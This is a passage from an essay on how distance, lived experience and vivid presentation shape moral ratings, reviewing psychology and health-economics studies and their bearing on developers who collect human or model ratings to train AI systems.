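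Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, applied this idea to morality. They predicted that people judging a distant act would give more weight to moral principles, which are abstract, and less to excuses, which tend to be concrete details of the situation. In their studies, participants condemned offensive acts more severely when they imagined them further away in time or from another person's point of view. They also judged good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, more positively when the acts were further in the future.

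Gong and Medin (2012) found the reverse. They had some people repeatedly explain *why* they would look after their health, to prompt abstract thinking, and others *how* they would do it, to prompt concrete thinking. The second group then judged moral offences more harshly. In Gong and Medin's repeat of one of the 2008 experiments, 36 Americans also judged offences more harshly when they were set in the near future.

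Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, used the original materials with students in Belgrade to try to settle whether psychological distance affects moral judgement. The stories included a family eating its dead dog and a woman cleaning her house with a national flag.

| What the researchers varied | Students | Average ratings | Result |
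|---|---|---|---|
| Offences tomorrow or next year | 116 | −2.44 and −2.32, where −5 is very wrong | No reliable difference |
| Offences from one's own or another person's viewpoint | 105 | 3.47 and 3.91, where 5 is most wrong | Harsher from another's viewpoint |
| Good acts tomorrow or in a year | 84 | 4.87 and 4.55, where 7 is most virtuous | No reliable difference |
| Offences after thinking about "how" or "why" | 48 | −1.72 and −0.83, where −5 is most unacceptable | Harsher after "how" |

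Delay made judgements harsher in the Israeli laboratory and milder in the American one, and had no reliable effect in the Serbian one. When Žeželj and Jokić pooled all 210 participants, the average effect of delay was close to zero. The effect of viewpoint was more consistent and remained when they added the 40 participants from the original Israeli study.

Changing the viewpoint probably didn't make anyone more distant from the people affected, though. In the distant condition, participants thought of a specific person they knew and judged the events from a third-person viewpoint. Some may have reported what they expected this person to think, and people may expect their acquaintances to be stricter than they are themselves. If so, when developers ask raters to answer as "a typical user" would, the raters may attribute to that user a disapproval they don't feel themselves. Most of the stories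 also have no obvious victim, so they provide little evidence about sympathy for someone who suffers.

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 adults to judge acts with clear victims, including theft, wife-beating, bribery and rape. The participants came from five small-scale societies (such as the Tsimane' of South America), a Ukrainian village and two Californian cities. They rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", then rated it again supposing that an authority figure had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they were long ago or far away. An authority's approval had a reliable effect in four.

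Participants judged distant wrongs less harshly, which is the opposite of what construal level theory predicts. Fessler and colleagues suggest that people evolved to condemn acts mainly when doing so protects their reputation and deters harm to themselves, which is usually when the acts happen nearby and in the present. If so, the participants gave distant wrongs less weight without having learned anything new about them.

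The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The "far away" version also placed the act in another society, where participants may have thought that different rules applied. The analysis also included only acts that a participant had first rated "bad" or "extremely bad". A participant who had already chosen the lowest point could only repeat that rating or give a milder one, so some of the shift could come from ordinary inconsistency. But the pattern appeared in very different societies, and distance probably has some effect when it also means belonging to another group.

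Distance may also change which facts people rely on without changing how harshly they judge overall. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, a 2015 study, near and distant participants judged someone called Alex about equally harshly overall, but distant participants gave more weight to "distal intent", meaning whether Alex had the harmful goal in mind. When he did, distant participants' ratings of his responsibility rose from 3.87 to 5.70, while near participants' rose only from 4.19 to 5.02. *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, a 2024 paper, describes similar results for a killing 75 years ago compared with one two weeks ago, and for an event in Russia compared with one in Canada, where the participants lived. Near observers gave relatively more weight to whether the person had control over the physical act.

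Everyone read the same facts about intent, so proximity changed how much weight they gave those facts. A developer who compared only average ratings would miss this, because two groups of raters could give the same average score to a set of answers and still teach a reward model different rules about when to excuse someone.

### Replications of construal level theory

All of this work assumes that distance makes people think more abstractly, but a large test has cast doubt on that assumption. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) collected data from 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. Each participant imagined everyday actions as near or distant in one of four ways, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each action. For example, they could describe locking a door as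 "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations (d), where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Positive values mean more abstract descriptions at a distance.

| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Effect (d) | Effect in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | A new home near one's own city or in a distant one | 0.04 | 0.55 |
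| Social | A similar or dissimilar person | −0.27 | No direct original |
| Likelihood | A friend with a 95% or 5% chance of moving | 0.03 | No direct original |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and reliably different from zero. Out of 19 actions, participants on average described 9.41 abstractly when imagining next year and 9.09 when imagining tomorrow. The original studies found much larger effects with 32 and 68 participants.

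Flattery can explain the reversed result for social distance. Most of the abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering, and people may have preferred to describe someone like themselves in flattering terms. When Calderon and colleagues took flattery into account, the effect disappeared (d = 0.006). Studies of raters could easily have the same problem, since closeness might seem to change raters' judgement when it only changes how polite they are.

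A critical commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports an effect of time in a reanalysis of some of the data and in a new study. The complaint about inattention has some force, since 17.4% of participants failed a question about the instructions, but excluding them hardly changed the estimates. Participants' answers about how near or distant the imagined situations felt also differed greatly between the near and distant versions, with d between 0.98 and 1.98. The critics object that these questions didn't test the actual manipulations, and each participant did answer about a part of the study they hadn't taken.

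Other evidence counts against the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly selected studies with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 failed to replicate. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of older studies, which estimated that the average effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero after correcting for publication bias.

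None of this evidence directly tests moral judgement, and distance could affect it without making anyone think abstractly. But the evidence removes much of the reason to expect distant raters to be more principled. A developer shouldn't set cases a year in the future, or tell raters to imagine strangers, in the hope that the raters will apply principles more consistently.

### Judging an act and carrying it out

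Raters mostly judge which answer is better and rarely have to act on that judgement. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, a 2013 study, presented 24 dilemmas to 240 people and asked some of them whether an action was acceptable and others whether they would do it. A close relationship with the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable. The number of people who would benefit made no difference to either answer.

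Someone might think it acceptable to sacrifice a brother to save five strangers and still refuse to do it. The relationship is a fact about the case, but it doesn't change how many people die, so the refusal reflects the person's attachment to his or her brother. Raters should therefore show less partiality when asked "Is this acceptable?" than when asked "Would you do this?" This helps a developer who wants impartial ratings, but it could also lead an assistant that helps people with their own decisions to recommend things they would find unbearable.

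Both of those questions were hypothetical. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) made the choice appear real in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Participants in a laboratory saw a cage with five mice and another with one. They believed that the five would soon receive a painful but non-lethal electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to a set of traditional hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

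Plunkett and Greene (2019) dispute the common reading of the mouse study as showing that hypothetical dilemmas are useless. *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* argues that researchers designed such dilemmas to reveal how people think, and never mainly to predict their behaviour. Most people also favoured saving the five mice, whether they imagined the experiment or took part in it. For training, the gap of 18 percentage points between these two groups is more relevant, because a rater's task resembles the imagined version.

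Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found a difference in the same direction using virtual reality in *Virtual Morality*. Participants could push a person off a footbridge to save several others from an approaching train. More of them pushed in the simulation than endorsed pushing when they read the dilemma as text. Participants' hearts also beat faster in the simulation. This is surprising if closeness makes people reluctant to harm someone directly. However, participants knew that nobody would die, and some may have treated the scene as a game in which they were expected to do something.

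*Up Close & Personal* (2022), an unreviewed preprint, reports the opposite pattern for written dilemmas. People found it less acceptable to kill one person to save many when the dilemma was psychologically near. Nearness there was a feature of the story, whereas participants in the mouse and footbridge studies had to act. Both results could hold if a vivid story makes the victim more prominent and a real button makes people feel responsible for those they fail to save, but no study has properly tested this explanation.

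Having to act can also bring self-interest into a person's judgement. In *What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), people could keep money or give it up to spare someone else painful shocks. Those who faced a real choice kept more money than those who only imagined it. They learned from the real choice how much they wanted the money, but gained no better reason to let someone else suffer.

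In all of these experiments, the people who acted knew much the same facts about the consequences as those who only judged. They may have learned something about how the decision feels, but the main change seems to be in how much weight they gave different considerations. Bringing raters closer to action therefore wouldn't automatically make their ratings more accurate. The studies do give developers a reason not to treat ratings of an agent's conduct as predictions of what the raters would do in its place. People who act can be more self-interested than judgements alone would suggest, but they can also be more willing to save more lives.

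### Patients and the public

Health economists have long argued about whose ratings to use when people with direct experience disagree with everyone else. They rate states of health on a scale from 0, as bad as being dead, to 1, full health. A common method is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life with an illness. If someone thinks six years in full health are as good as ten with the illness, the illness gets a value of 0.6. Multiplying this value by the number of years lived with the illness gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health authorities use to compare treatments.

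Patients often give their own condition a higher value than the public does. Sackett and Torrance (1978), in *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public*, found that the public valued life on hospital dialysis at about 0.39 and dialysis patients at 0.56. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990) found a similar gap in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?* People with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, valued the condition at 0.92, while patients without one valued it at 0.80. The gap varies with the condition and the method, and some studies have found no gap.

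Such gaps can reverse a decision. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. One provides ten years of dialysis to a patient who would otherwise die. The other provides a transplant that restores full health to a patient who would otherwise spend ten years on dialysis.

| Whose values | Ten more years on dialysis | Ten years of full health instead of dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| The public's (0.39) | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 QALYs |
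| Patients' (0.56) | 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4 QALYs |

Patients rate life on dialysis higher than the public does. Using their ratings instead of the public's therefore raises the value of keeping someone alive on dialysis and lowers the value of curing them with a transplant, so listening to patients doesn't always help them.

One explanation of the gap is that healthy people underestimate how much patients adapt by learning new skills, rearranging their days and finding other things to enjoy. Another is that healthy people focus on the loss. When asked about dialysis, they picture the machine and forget that patients also watch television, argue with their families and enjoy their dinner. On either explanation, the public is factually mistaken about patients' lives.

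In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) compared the explanations. They had members of the public rate life with a disability, and used several exercises to widen their attention to the parts of life that a disability would leave unchanged. These exercises didn't raise the ratings, but one that made people think about how they had adapted to past bad events did. This favours the explanation that people overlook adaptation, although the attention exercises may just have been too weak.

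Another possibility is that patients use the scale differently, so that "good" comes to mean good for someone in their condition. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) provides some evidence against this. Dialysis patients and healthy people reported their mood many times during a week. The two groups' moods were similar, though healthy people predicted that patients would feel much worse than the patients reported. A patient reporting a passing mood is less likely to make allowances for being ill, but still might.

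Experience isn't a perfect guide, either. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) found that people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. If experience simply taught people the truth, former patients should agree with current ones. Perhaps former patients misremember the condition, or perhaps current patients have an interest in thinking well of a life they can't change.

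Adaptation combines new information with changes in what people value. A patient who discovers that dialysis leaves time for friends has learned something the public could use. A keen climber who stops caring about mountains after losing the use of her legs has changed what she values. Her later rating is accurate about how satisfied she is, but it doesn't follow that the loss was small. Gabriel's worry about people who learn to want less when they have little also applies to her rating, although she may reasonably answer that healthy people overrate mountains.

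The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Under its 2022 methods manual, patients normally describe their own health on a standard questionnaire, and a representative sample of the UK public provides the values attached to those descriptions. The usual argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund the service, any of them might need it, and they have no special interest in one disease. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency, by contrast, has preferred values from people who have the condition.

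In Coyne's terms, NICE treats patients as evidence about their health and the public more like an authority on how to spend public money. This division is sensible, but it doesn't prevent the public from making errors. If people undervalue life on dialysis because they don't know that patients adapt, their authority to set priorities isn't a reason to leave them misinformed. Telling them about adaptation before they answer would correct some of the error and still leave the decision to them.

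The health studies apply more directly to paid raters than the trolley experiments do, because raters also read brief descriptions of lives they haven't led. Suppose someone about to start dialysis asks an assistant what life will be like. Healthy raters may prefer an answer that is far too gloomy because it matches what they imagine. Ratings from patients would help, but a developer should check them against other evidence, such as the mood reports, and be careful about using them to decide between a cure and longer life.

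### Experiences that raters have not had

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they can't learn any other way. Nobody can fully know what a durian tastes like without eating one. Some experiences, such as having a child, also change what people want. A childless person who tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining parenthood doesn't know what it will be like, and can't assume that their present preferences will last.

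What can a system trained on human feedback learn from raters who haven't had the experience in question? In a well-known early demonstration of the method, raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of short clips and picking the one that looked more like a backflip. They could recognise a backflip by sight without ever having done one. Raters who compare two answers about whether to have a child, or whether a deaf adult should get a cochlear implant, can check the facts and the tone, but if they haven't had the experience themselves, they may be unable to tell which answer describes it correctly.

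Asking only those who have had the experience solves part of this problem. Parents know what parenthood is like, but it has also changed them, and most people are reluctant to say they would be better off without their children. Like the climber's, their ratings reflect both what they learned and how their experience changed the way they weigh things. The same difficulty arose for the ideal adviser, who had to live many lives to compare them. Paul proposes that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant could explain that choice without predicting that the user will be glad they made it.

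When developers can't find people with the relevant experience, they might tell raters to imagine themselves in the position of the people affected. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this common advice in 25 experiments. Participants predicted such things as strangers' emotions from their faces, whether someone was lying, and which activities their spouses would enjoy. Some were told to take the other person's perspective. Most people in a preliminary test expected this to improve accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Overall, it slightly reduced accuracy, and it sometimes made participants more confident.

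Taking the other person's perspective made people rely less on their own views, but it didn't give them anything more accurate to use instead. In the final experiment, participants who could talk to the other person became more accurate. The tasks concerned thoughts, feelings and preferences rather than morality, but raters often need to know these things about the people an answer affects. A healthy rater who imagines being a dialysis patient still knows only what a healthy person knows about dialysis. A developer could instead let raters read patients' own accounts or question patients before rating. This would give raters some of the information that comes with closeness without requiring them to share the patients' ties or interests.

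## What vividness does to judgement

Vividness is how concretely and emotionally a case comes across to a rater, whether through someone's presentation or the rater's own imagination. A patient's account of dialysis can teach a rater what it is like, and a moving account may also change how much the rater cares.

Vividness often accompanies proximity, but not always. Film of a flood in Bangladesh, with a father carrying his daughter through the water, makes the event vivid to someone watching in Norway. Someone in Leeds who reads that the city had 14 more winter deaths than last year gets only a faint impression of those deaths, though they may have happened in the next street.

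A developer can't easily move raters closer to an event, but every text it gives them is vivid to some degree. In the relief case, the child in the town (option A) has a name and the twenty children at risk abroad (option B) don't. The developer could make everything vivid, as Firth did by having his ideal observer imagine all the facts at once, or it could strip the vividness out. Which is better depends on whether vividness corrects judgement or distorts it.

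### Brandt's vivid exposure to the facts

People can know a fact for years without it affecting what they want. Suppose a woman has disliked all dogs since one bit her when she was four, even though she now knows that most are harmless. If she repeatedly pictured gentle dogs in detail, her dislike might fade, and that would look like an improvement.

Richard Brandt built a theory of rational desire on this kind of change in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though it isn't a treatment that any therapist offers. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, and Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, both describe it. It works roughly as follows:

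1. Take something the person wants or dislikes for its own sake, apart from its likely consequences.
2. Collect the relevant information. This can include the accepted science of the day, facts that public evidence supports, and principles of logic. An item is relevant if thinking about it would affect this desire in particular.
3. Have the person bring this information to mind repeatedly, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time".
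4. Keep out other influences, including the prestige of whoever supplies the facts, evaluative language, rewards, punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation.
5. See which desires remain. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it would disappear.

Brandt excluded the influences in the fourth step because each could bring in somebody else's values. He wanted only facts and logic to shape a person's desires, so that he could replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire.

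The procedure is attractive for ratings because it tests a preference without anyone having to decide first which preference is correct. Ruth, the townsperson who immediately picked the answer recommending A, might know that B prevents more deaths on average but hardly think about those deaths. A developer following Brandt would have her picture the children abroad and their families many times, along with the child in the town. Her preference for A would count as irrational if it disappeared and rational if it survived, even though it favours a neighbour.

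That second result shows how easily a desire can pass the test. Sennett points out that someone who eats compulsively may be fully aware of the danger and still want to eat. Under Brandt's definition, this desire is rational because knowing the facts doesn't remove it. Brandt accepted this consequence for desires learned so firmly in early life that nothing would extinguish them.

Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups. Vivid facts would remove irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and leave non-rational ones unchanged. This seems better than Brandt's version. If no fact about any child affected Ruth's preference for A, a developer would have learned that the preference is hard to change, which is a poor reason to train on it.

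### Many accurate pictures of the same facts

Brandt's third step also assumes that there is an ideally vivid way to represent a fact. Velleman argues that there isn't, because people can represent the same facts in many ways, and what they want may depend on which one they use.

The 10% risk to each of the twenty children can be represented accurately and vividly in more than one way. A designer could show twenty faces and shade two of them to represent the average number of deaths. A film-maker could follow one mother as she waits to find out whether her son is ill. A writer could describe an ordinary morning in a school where most of the pupils will be fine. The film might make a rater desperate to choose B, while the description of the school might leave the same rater fairly calm. If none of these representations is the ideal one, "the desire that survives ideally vivid exposure" doesn't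 identify a single desire.

A defender of Brandt could have the rater see all of them, but someone would still have to choose how many of each to show, in what order and how often. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, makes a related objection to the repetition. It argues that Brandt confuses conditioning, in which repeated associations change a person's responses, with deliberation, in which the person considers reasons. On this view, his procedure can at best separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. A rater who switches to B after seeing the same photograph fifty times may have come to prefer it much as people come to like a tune from an advertisement.

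Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), gives cases in which vividness moves people without informing them. A dinner guest knows that the other guests' innards are digesting the meal, but she normally doesn't think about it. If she pictured it in detail, she might lose all wish to eat in company. She would have learned nothing new, though, and it would be odd to say that her wish to dine with friends had been irrational.

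The woman who dislikes dogs learns nothing new either, which is a difficulty for Brandt. In both cases a familiar fact becomes vivid and a desire changes. Most people would welcome the change in her but regret the change in the dinner guest, so they must be using some standard besides vividness. Perhaps the difference is that her dislike of dogs was out of proportion to the danger and picturing gentle dogs corrected that, whereas digestion gives the dinner guest no reason to avoid her friends. This is a sensible standard, but applying it requires a view about which feelings suit which facts.

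Sympathy clearly suits the facts of the relief budget, since children may die. The dispute is about how much sympathy is right, and making a case more vivid doesn't show that. Sobel's rationale for informed judgement applies where a rater has misunderstood an option. If Ruth imagines that the families abroad grieve less because child deaths are common there, a mother's account could correct her, but once she understands, ten more accounts would mostly add pressure.

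### Identified and statistical victims

In 1987 a toddler named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000 to help her. Most children who die of preventable causes receive far less publicity and money. People tend to help a particular person more than anonymous others, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

Donors might have been responding to what they knew about Jessica. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to rule out this explanation by identifying people without describing them. In their laboratory study, participants compensated people for lost money more readily if it was already settled who the losers were than if that was still undecided. In a field study, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen a family from a list than when it would choose one later. Donors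 learned nothing about the family in either version.

These results separate identification from vividness, and the relief case involves both. It is already settled that the child in the town will die without help. A developer could name all twenty children abroad and describe each in detail, and raters still couldn't tell which ones would die. Equally vivid descriptions would therefore leave part of the difference in place.

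The best-known experiments combined an identified victim with a vivid story. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph. A second group read figures about hunger affecting millions in Africa, and a third received both.

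According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, people gave an average of $2.38 in response to Rokia's story alone, $1.14 in response to the figures alone and $1.43 in response to both. Adding the figures to the story cut gifts by 40%, even though it gave people more information about the suffering. In another of the experiments, encouraging people to respond with feeling before they decided raised gifts to Rokia by 96%, while encouraging analytical thought raised gifts in response to the figures by only 5%.

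The gap narrowed mainly because people gave less to Rokia. This is a sign of success if the aim is to treat victims consistently, but a developer who removes the influence of a vivid story could likewise end up with raters who care equally little about everybody.

### What the replication changed

Later evidence makes it doubtful that the effect is this large, or that it exists in such settings. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined the available experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Identification therefore accounts for 0.25% of the variation in helping (the square of the correlation). Even this may be an overestimate, since journals are more likely to publish positive results. Feldman reports in a signed peer review that a later reanalysis corrected for this bias and reduced the correlation to 0.002.

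Feldman also helped carry out the reanalysis and a large replication. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reported a preregistered replication of two of the 2007 experiments with 1,004 people. They found no identifiable victim effect. They estimated that identification accounted for 0.0% of the variation in donations, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper bound was 0.3%.

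Participants in the replication only said how much they would give, whereas the 2007 donors gave up part of their own pay. This could explain the difference. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) list donations among the areas where answers to hypothetical questions have not matched behaviour. The replication therefore doesn't show whether a real appeal about Rokia would raise more money. For training, though, the hypothetical version is more relevant, as it was in the study of electric shocks to mice.

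Maier and colleagues suggest that the original finding may be better understood as insensitivity to numbers, since their participants offered about as much to one child as to millions. If so, a developer should worry less that raters will favour a single vivid victim and more that they will overlook how many people are affected.

A simple model with invented values shows why. Suppose a rater's concern about n expected deaths is proportional to n^a, and vivid details multiply concern for the child in the town by v. A prevents one death and B prevents two on average, so the rater prefers A when v is greater than 2^a.

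With a = 1, concern grows in proportion to the number of deaths, so the details would have to more than double the rater's concern to make A win. With a = 0.5, an increase of about 41% would be enough, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41. With a = 0, the number of deaths makes no difference, so any extra concern the name produces makes A win. Removing the name would then leave the rater indifferent between the options, but would still give the second life no weight. If Maier and colleagues are right, a developer needs to help raters take numbers into account, which toning down the stories won't do.

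Other studies suggest that vivid presentation affects feelings more reliably than choices. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a 2024 paper, compared appeals with and without a picture and description of a child. In one experiment, the picture and description strengthened participants' emotions but didn't make them more willing to donate. In another, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer produced stronger emotions than a description of the hospital's work, but its readers were willing to give less. The amounts also changed when participants reported their emotions before saying what they would give, so a developer who asks raters how a case makes them feel may alter the rating that follows.

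Researchers also disagree about what happens as the number of victims grows. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on charts about suffering, describes work by Västfjäll and colleagues in which donations were highest for Rokia alone and already lower for two children. Psychologists call this compassion fade. Several victims can receive more help if donors see them as a single unit, such as a family. By contrast, *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no reliable difference in donations, volunteering or support for policies between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. The paper's possible explanations include differences in how analytically people think and what they want their donations to achieve.

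Across these results, small changes in the material seem to produce anything from a large effect to a reversed one. This justifies testing whether a named child dominates raters' choices, using the actual raters and text, rather than assuming so.

### Empathy, pictures and fairness

In a 1995 paper on conflicts between compassion and justice, Batson and colleagues studied a case where helping one child meant taking help away from others, a tradeoff that none of the donation studies included. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. They could move her ahead of children who had a stronger claim because of their greater need or longer wait. The researchers told some participants to stay objective while listening and others to imagine how Sheri felt. In the first group, 33% moved her up the list, compared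 with 73% in the second.

Both groups heard the same interview, so the difference came from how they attended to it. Some participants may have learned something about her illness by imagining her feelings, but they learned nothing that way about the children she would overtake. This result is much stronger evidence that vividness can increase partiality than the finding that people give Rokia an extra dollar, because here favouring one child disadvantaged others.

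In another experiment in the same paper, people who favoured someone they felt empathy for still agreed that doing so was less fair and less moral. They apparently kept their standard of fairness and acted against it. Asking raters which option is fairer might therefore counteract some of the story's influence, though it would also signal to them that fairness is what matters.

An instruction to picture a case can favour some of the people involved even when it mentions all of them. Amit and Greene (2012), in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, studied mental images in dilemmas where killing one person would save several others. Their first experiment used memory tests to find out whether people thought more in pictures or in words, and those who relied more on pictures disapproved more of killing the one. In the second, people disapproved less when a task occupied their visual memory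 than when they did a matching verbal task. In the third, people tended to picture the person who would be killed more than those who would be saved, which may explain the first two results.

The relief case differs because nobody kills a child to save others, so the result may not carry over, though the explanation might. A particular child dying in a hospital bed is much easier to picture than a 10% risk. A developer who told raters to "visualise both options" could therefore make A more vivid while doing little for B. The virtual-reality studies, in which more people pushed someone off the footbridge, don't fit this explanation neatly, but their participants could also see the people on the track and had to act.

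### Language models as raters

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that using a language model as the rater would avoid these problems, even though a model can't be moved to tears. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a preprint, tests models for the identifiable victim effect and reports that alignment training and step-by-step reasoning amplify it. If so, models may show an effect that large studies have struggled to find in people. One possible reason is that their training text includes many charity appeals and probably accounts of the Rokia experiment.

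Models can also judge a person's character more favourably after learning that someone has wronged them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models from 2025 for this "virtuous victim" effect. On a nine-point scale of moral character, being a victim raised the scores by 0.5 points in DeepSeek V3.1, close to the human figure. The increase was 0.7 in Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4 in ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

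Details in a story can count against someone too. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, a paper on charitable giving, notes that identifying victims can reduce help when donors can blame them for their situation. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests something similar in models by having them rate and rank requests for aid and divide money among them. With neutral wording, the median model gave $165 more to people whose hardship had a structural cause than to people who had brought it on themselves. The gap rose to $381 when models were asked who was most deserving, and to $280 when they were asked who would benefit most, although the cause of someone's hardship needn't affect how much they would gain from the money. The paper cautions that the dollar amounts are specific to its short prompts.

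The more biographical detail a developer adds to make a case vivid, the more such cues the rater receives. If the description of the child in the town mentions that his parents ignored a doctor's advice, a model might give him less because of it. Leaving the detail out would be kinder to him, but somebody would have made that choice for the model.

Developers may also use models to write the descriptions. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), people divided a bonus among six donation appeals, some by humans and some by language models. The models' appeals received 52.7% of the money donated. This advantage is small, but if a model wrote about the children abroad and a tired employee wrote about the child in the town, the difference in writing quality could affect the ratings.

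A model could instead check descriptions for bias before raters see them. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding bias triggers in news, counts a text as triggering the identifiable victim effect if it uses one person's case to motivate a claim and leaves out the wider evidence. A personal story accompanied by statistics doesn't count. This rule is workable for journalists but would be too lenient for the relief case, where a text could give every figure for both options and still devote three paragraphs to one child and a single line to the other twenty.

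### Three ways to present the relief case

A developer who wants fair ratings could make both options equally vivid, make both equally abstract, or show raters both kinds of description. Each approach has problems in the relief case.

If each child gets a 100-word portrait to make them equally vivid, raters have to read 2,100 words, which takes about nine minutes at an ordinary speed. Few could keep twenty-one children in mind, and someone who compares dozens of answers a day would start to skim. Giving each option 100 words in total would solve the length problem but leave only five words for each child abroad.

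Twenty portraits would also exaggerate what B achieves. On average, eighteen of the twenty children would live without help. Raters who respond to faces would be comparing twenty with one, although the expected deaths are two and one. Showing only two of the twenty, chosen at random, would match the expected number, but it would suggest that these two are going to die and would hide the 12% chance that B saves nobody.

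*Evaluating Affective Objectives* also mentions that seeing the full extent of a need can make people feel that their help is pointless. Here that could weaken the appeal of both options, since A leaves twenty children at risk and B leaves one to die. The paper reports the suggestion that appeals should therefore leave out the wider picture. That might help a fundraiser, but a rater choosing between the two groups needs to know about both.

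The developer could instead describe both options in equally abstract terms: "The first option prevents one certain death. The second removes a 10% risk of death from each of 20 people, which prevents two deaths on average but has a 12% chance of preventing none." This takes a few seconds to read, and the result isn't affected by anyone's photograph.

The text also leaves out that these are children and that one lives in the town. Omitting their ages might seem harmless, since all of them would gain the same 40 years, but some raters think the town has a special duty to its own residents. They can't apply that view if they don't know where the child lives, so the developer has settled a moral question while appearing only to edit the prose. Stating the location plainly ("one resident of the town") would avoid this.

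Abstraction doesn't cure insensitivity to numbers, and might make it worse by giving raters nothing to help them feel what the numbers mean. One remedy comes from the "unit asking" technique in the 2024 donation experiments. Researchers first asked people what they would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group, and this made people willing to give more. For the relief case, a developer could first ask how important it is to remove a 10% risk of death from one child, then how important it is to do so for twenty. Donations aren't ratings, and a larger gift isn't necessarily a more accurate judgement, so this would need its own test.

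A rater who sees statistics and individual stories together doesn't necessarily gain the understanding that each gives separately. In the 2007 experiments, people shown both gave amounts much closer to those given for the figures alone than to those given for Rokia alone. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), which explores graphics that let viewers zoom from a whole crisis to single victims, suggests that combining the two may partly overcome the difficulty of feeling for large numbers, though compassion fade can cancel some of the benefit.

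The developer could keep the versions apart and have each rater judge the case twice, which would show who changes their mind. Half the raters would see the stories first, because the order of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgements. This method would also partly answer Velleman, because a preference that stays the same under several accurate descriptions doesn't depend on finding the ideal one.

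Training only on these stable preferences isn't a neutral choice, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 townspeople, 60 choose A after both the vivid and the abstract versions, 20 choose B after both, and 20 choose A after the vivid version but B after the abstract one.

| Ratings the developer uses | Share for A | Fitted difference r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid version only | 80% | 1.39 |
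| Abstract version only | 60% | 0.41 |
| Both versions | 70% | 0.85 |
| Only people who never switch | 75% | 1.10 |

A looks stronger when the 20 people who switch are dropped than when both versions are used. Some of those 20 may have been careless, but others may have been the only raters to respond to the information in each text. Some of the 60 may also have preferences as fixed as the compulsive eater's.

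In this example the town favours A however the developer presents the case, but with a mixed pool the presentation can change which option wins. Suppose half the raters come from the town and half from far away, and 30% of the distant raters choose A whichever version they read. The whole pool then favours A by 55% to 45% after the vivid version, and B by the same margin after the abstract one. A developer who records which version each rater saw can discover this reversal before training, but still has to decide how much sympathy the stories should have produced.

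## Four definitions of an impartial standpoint

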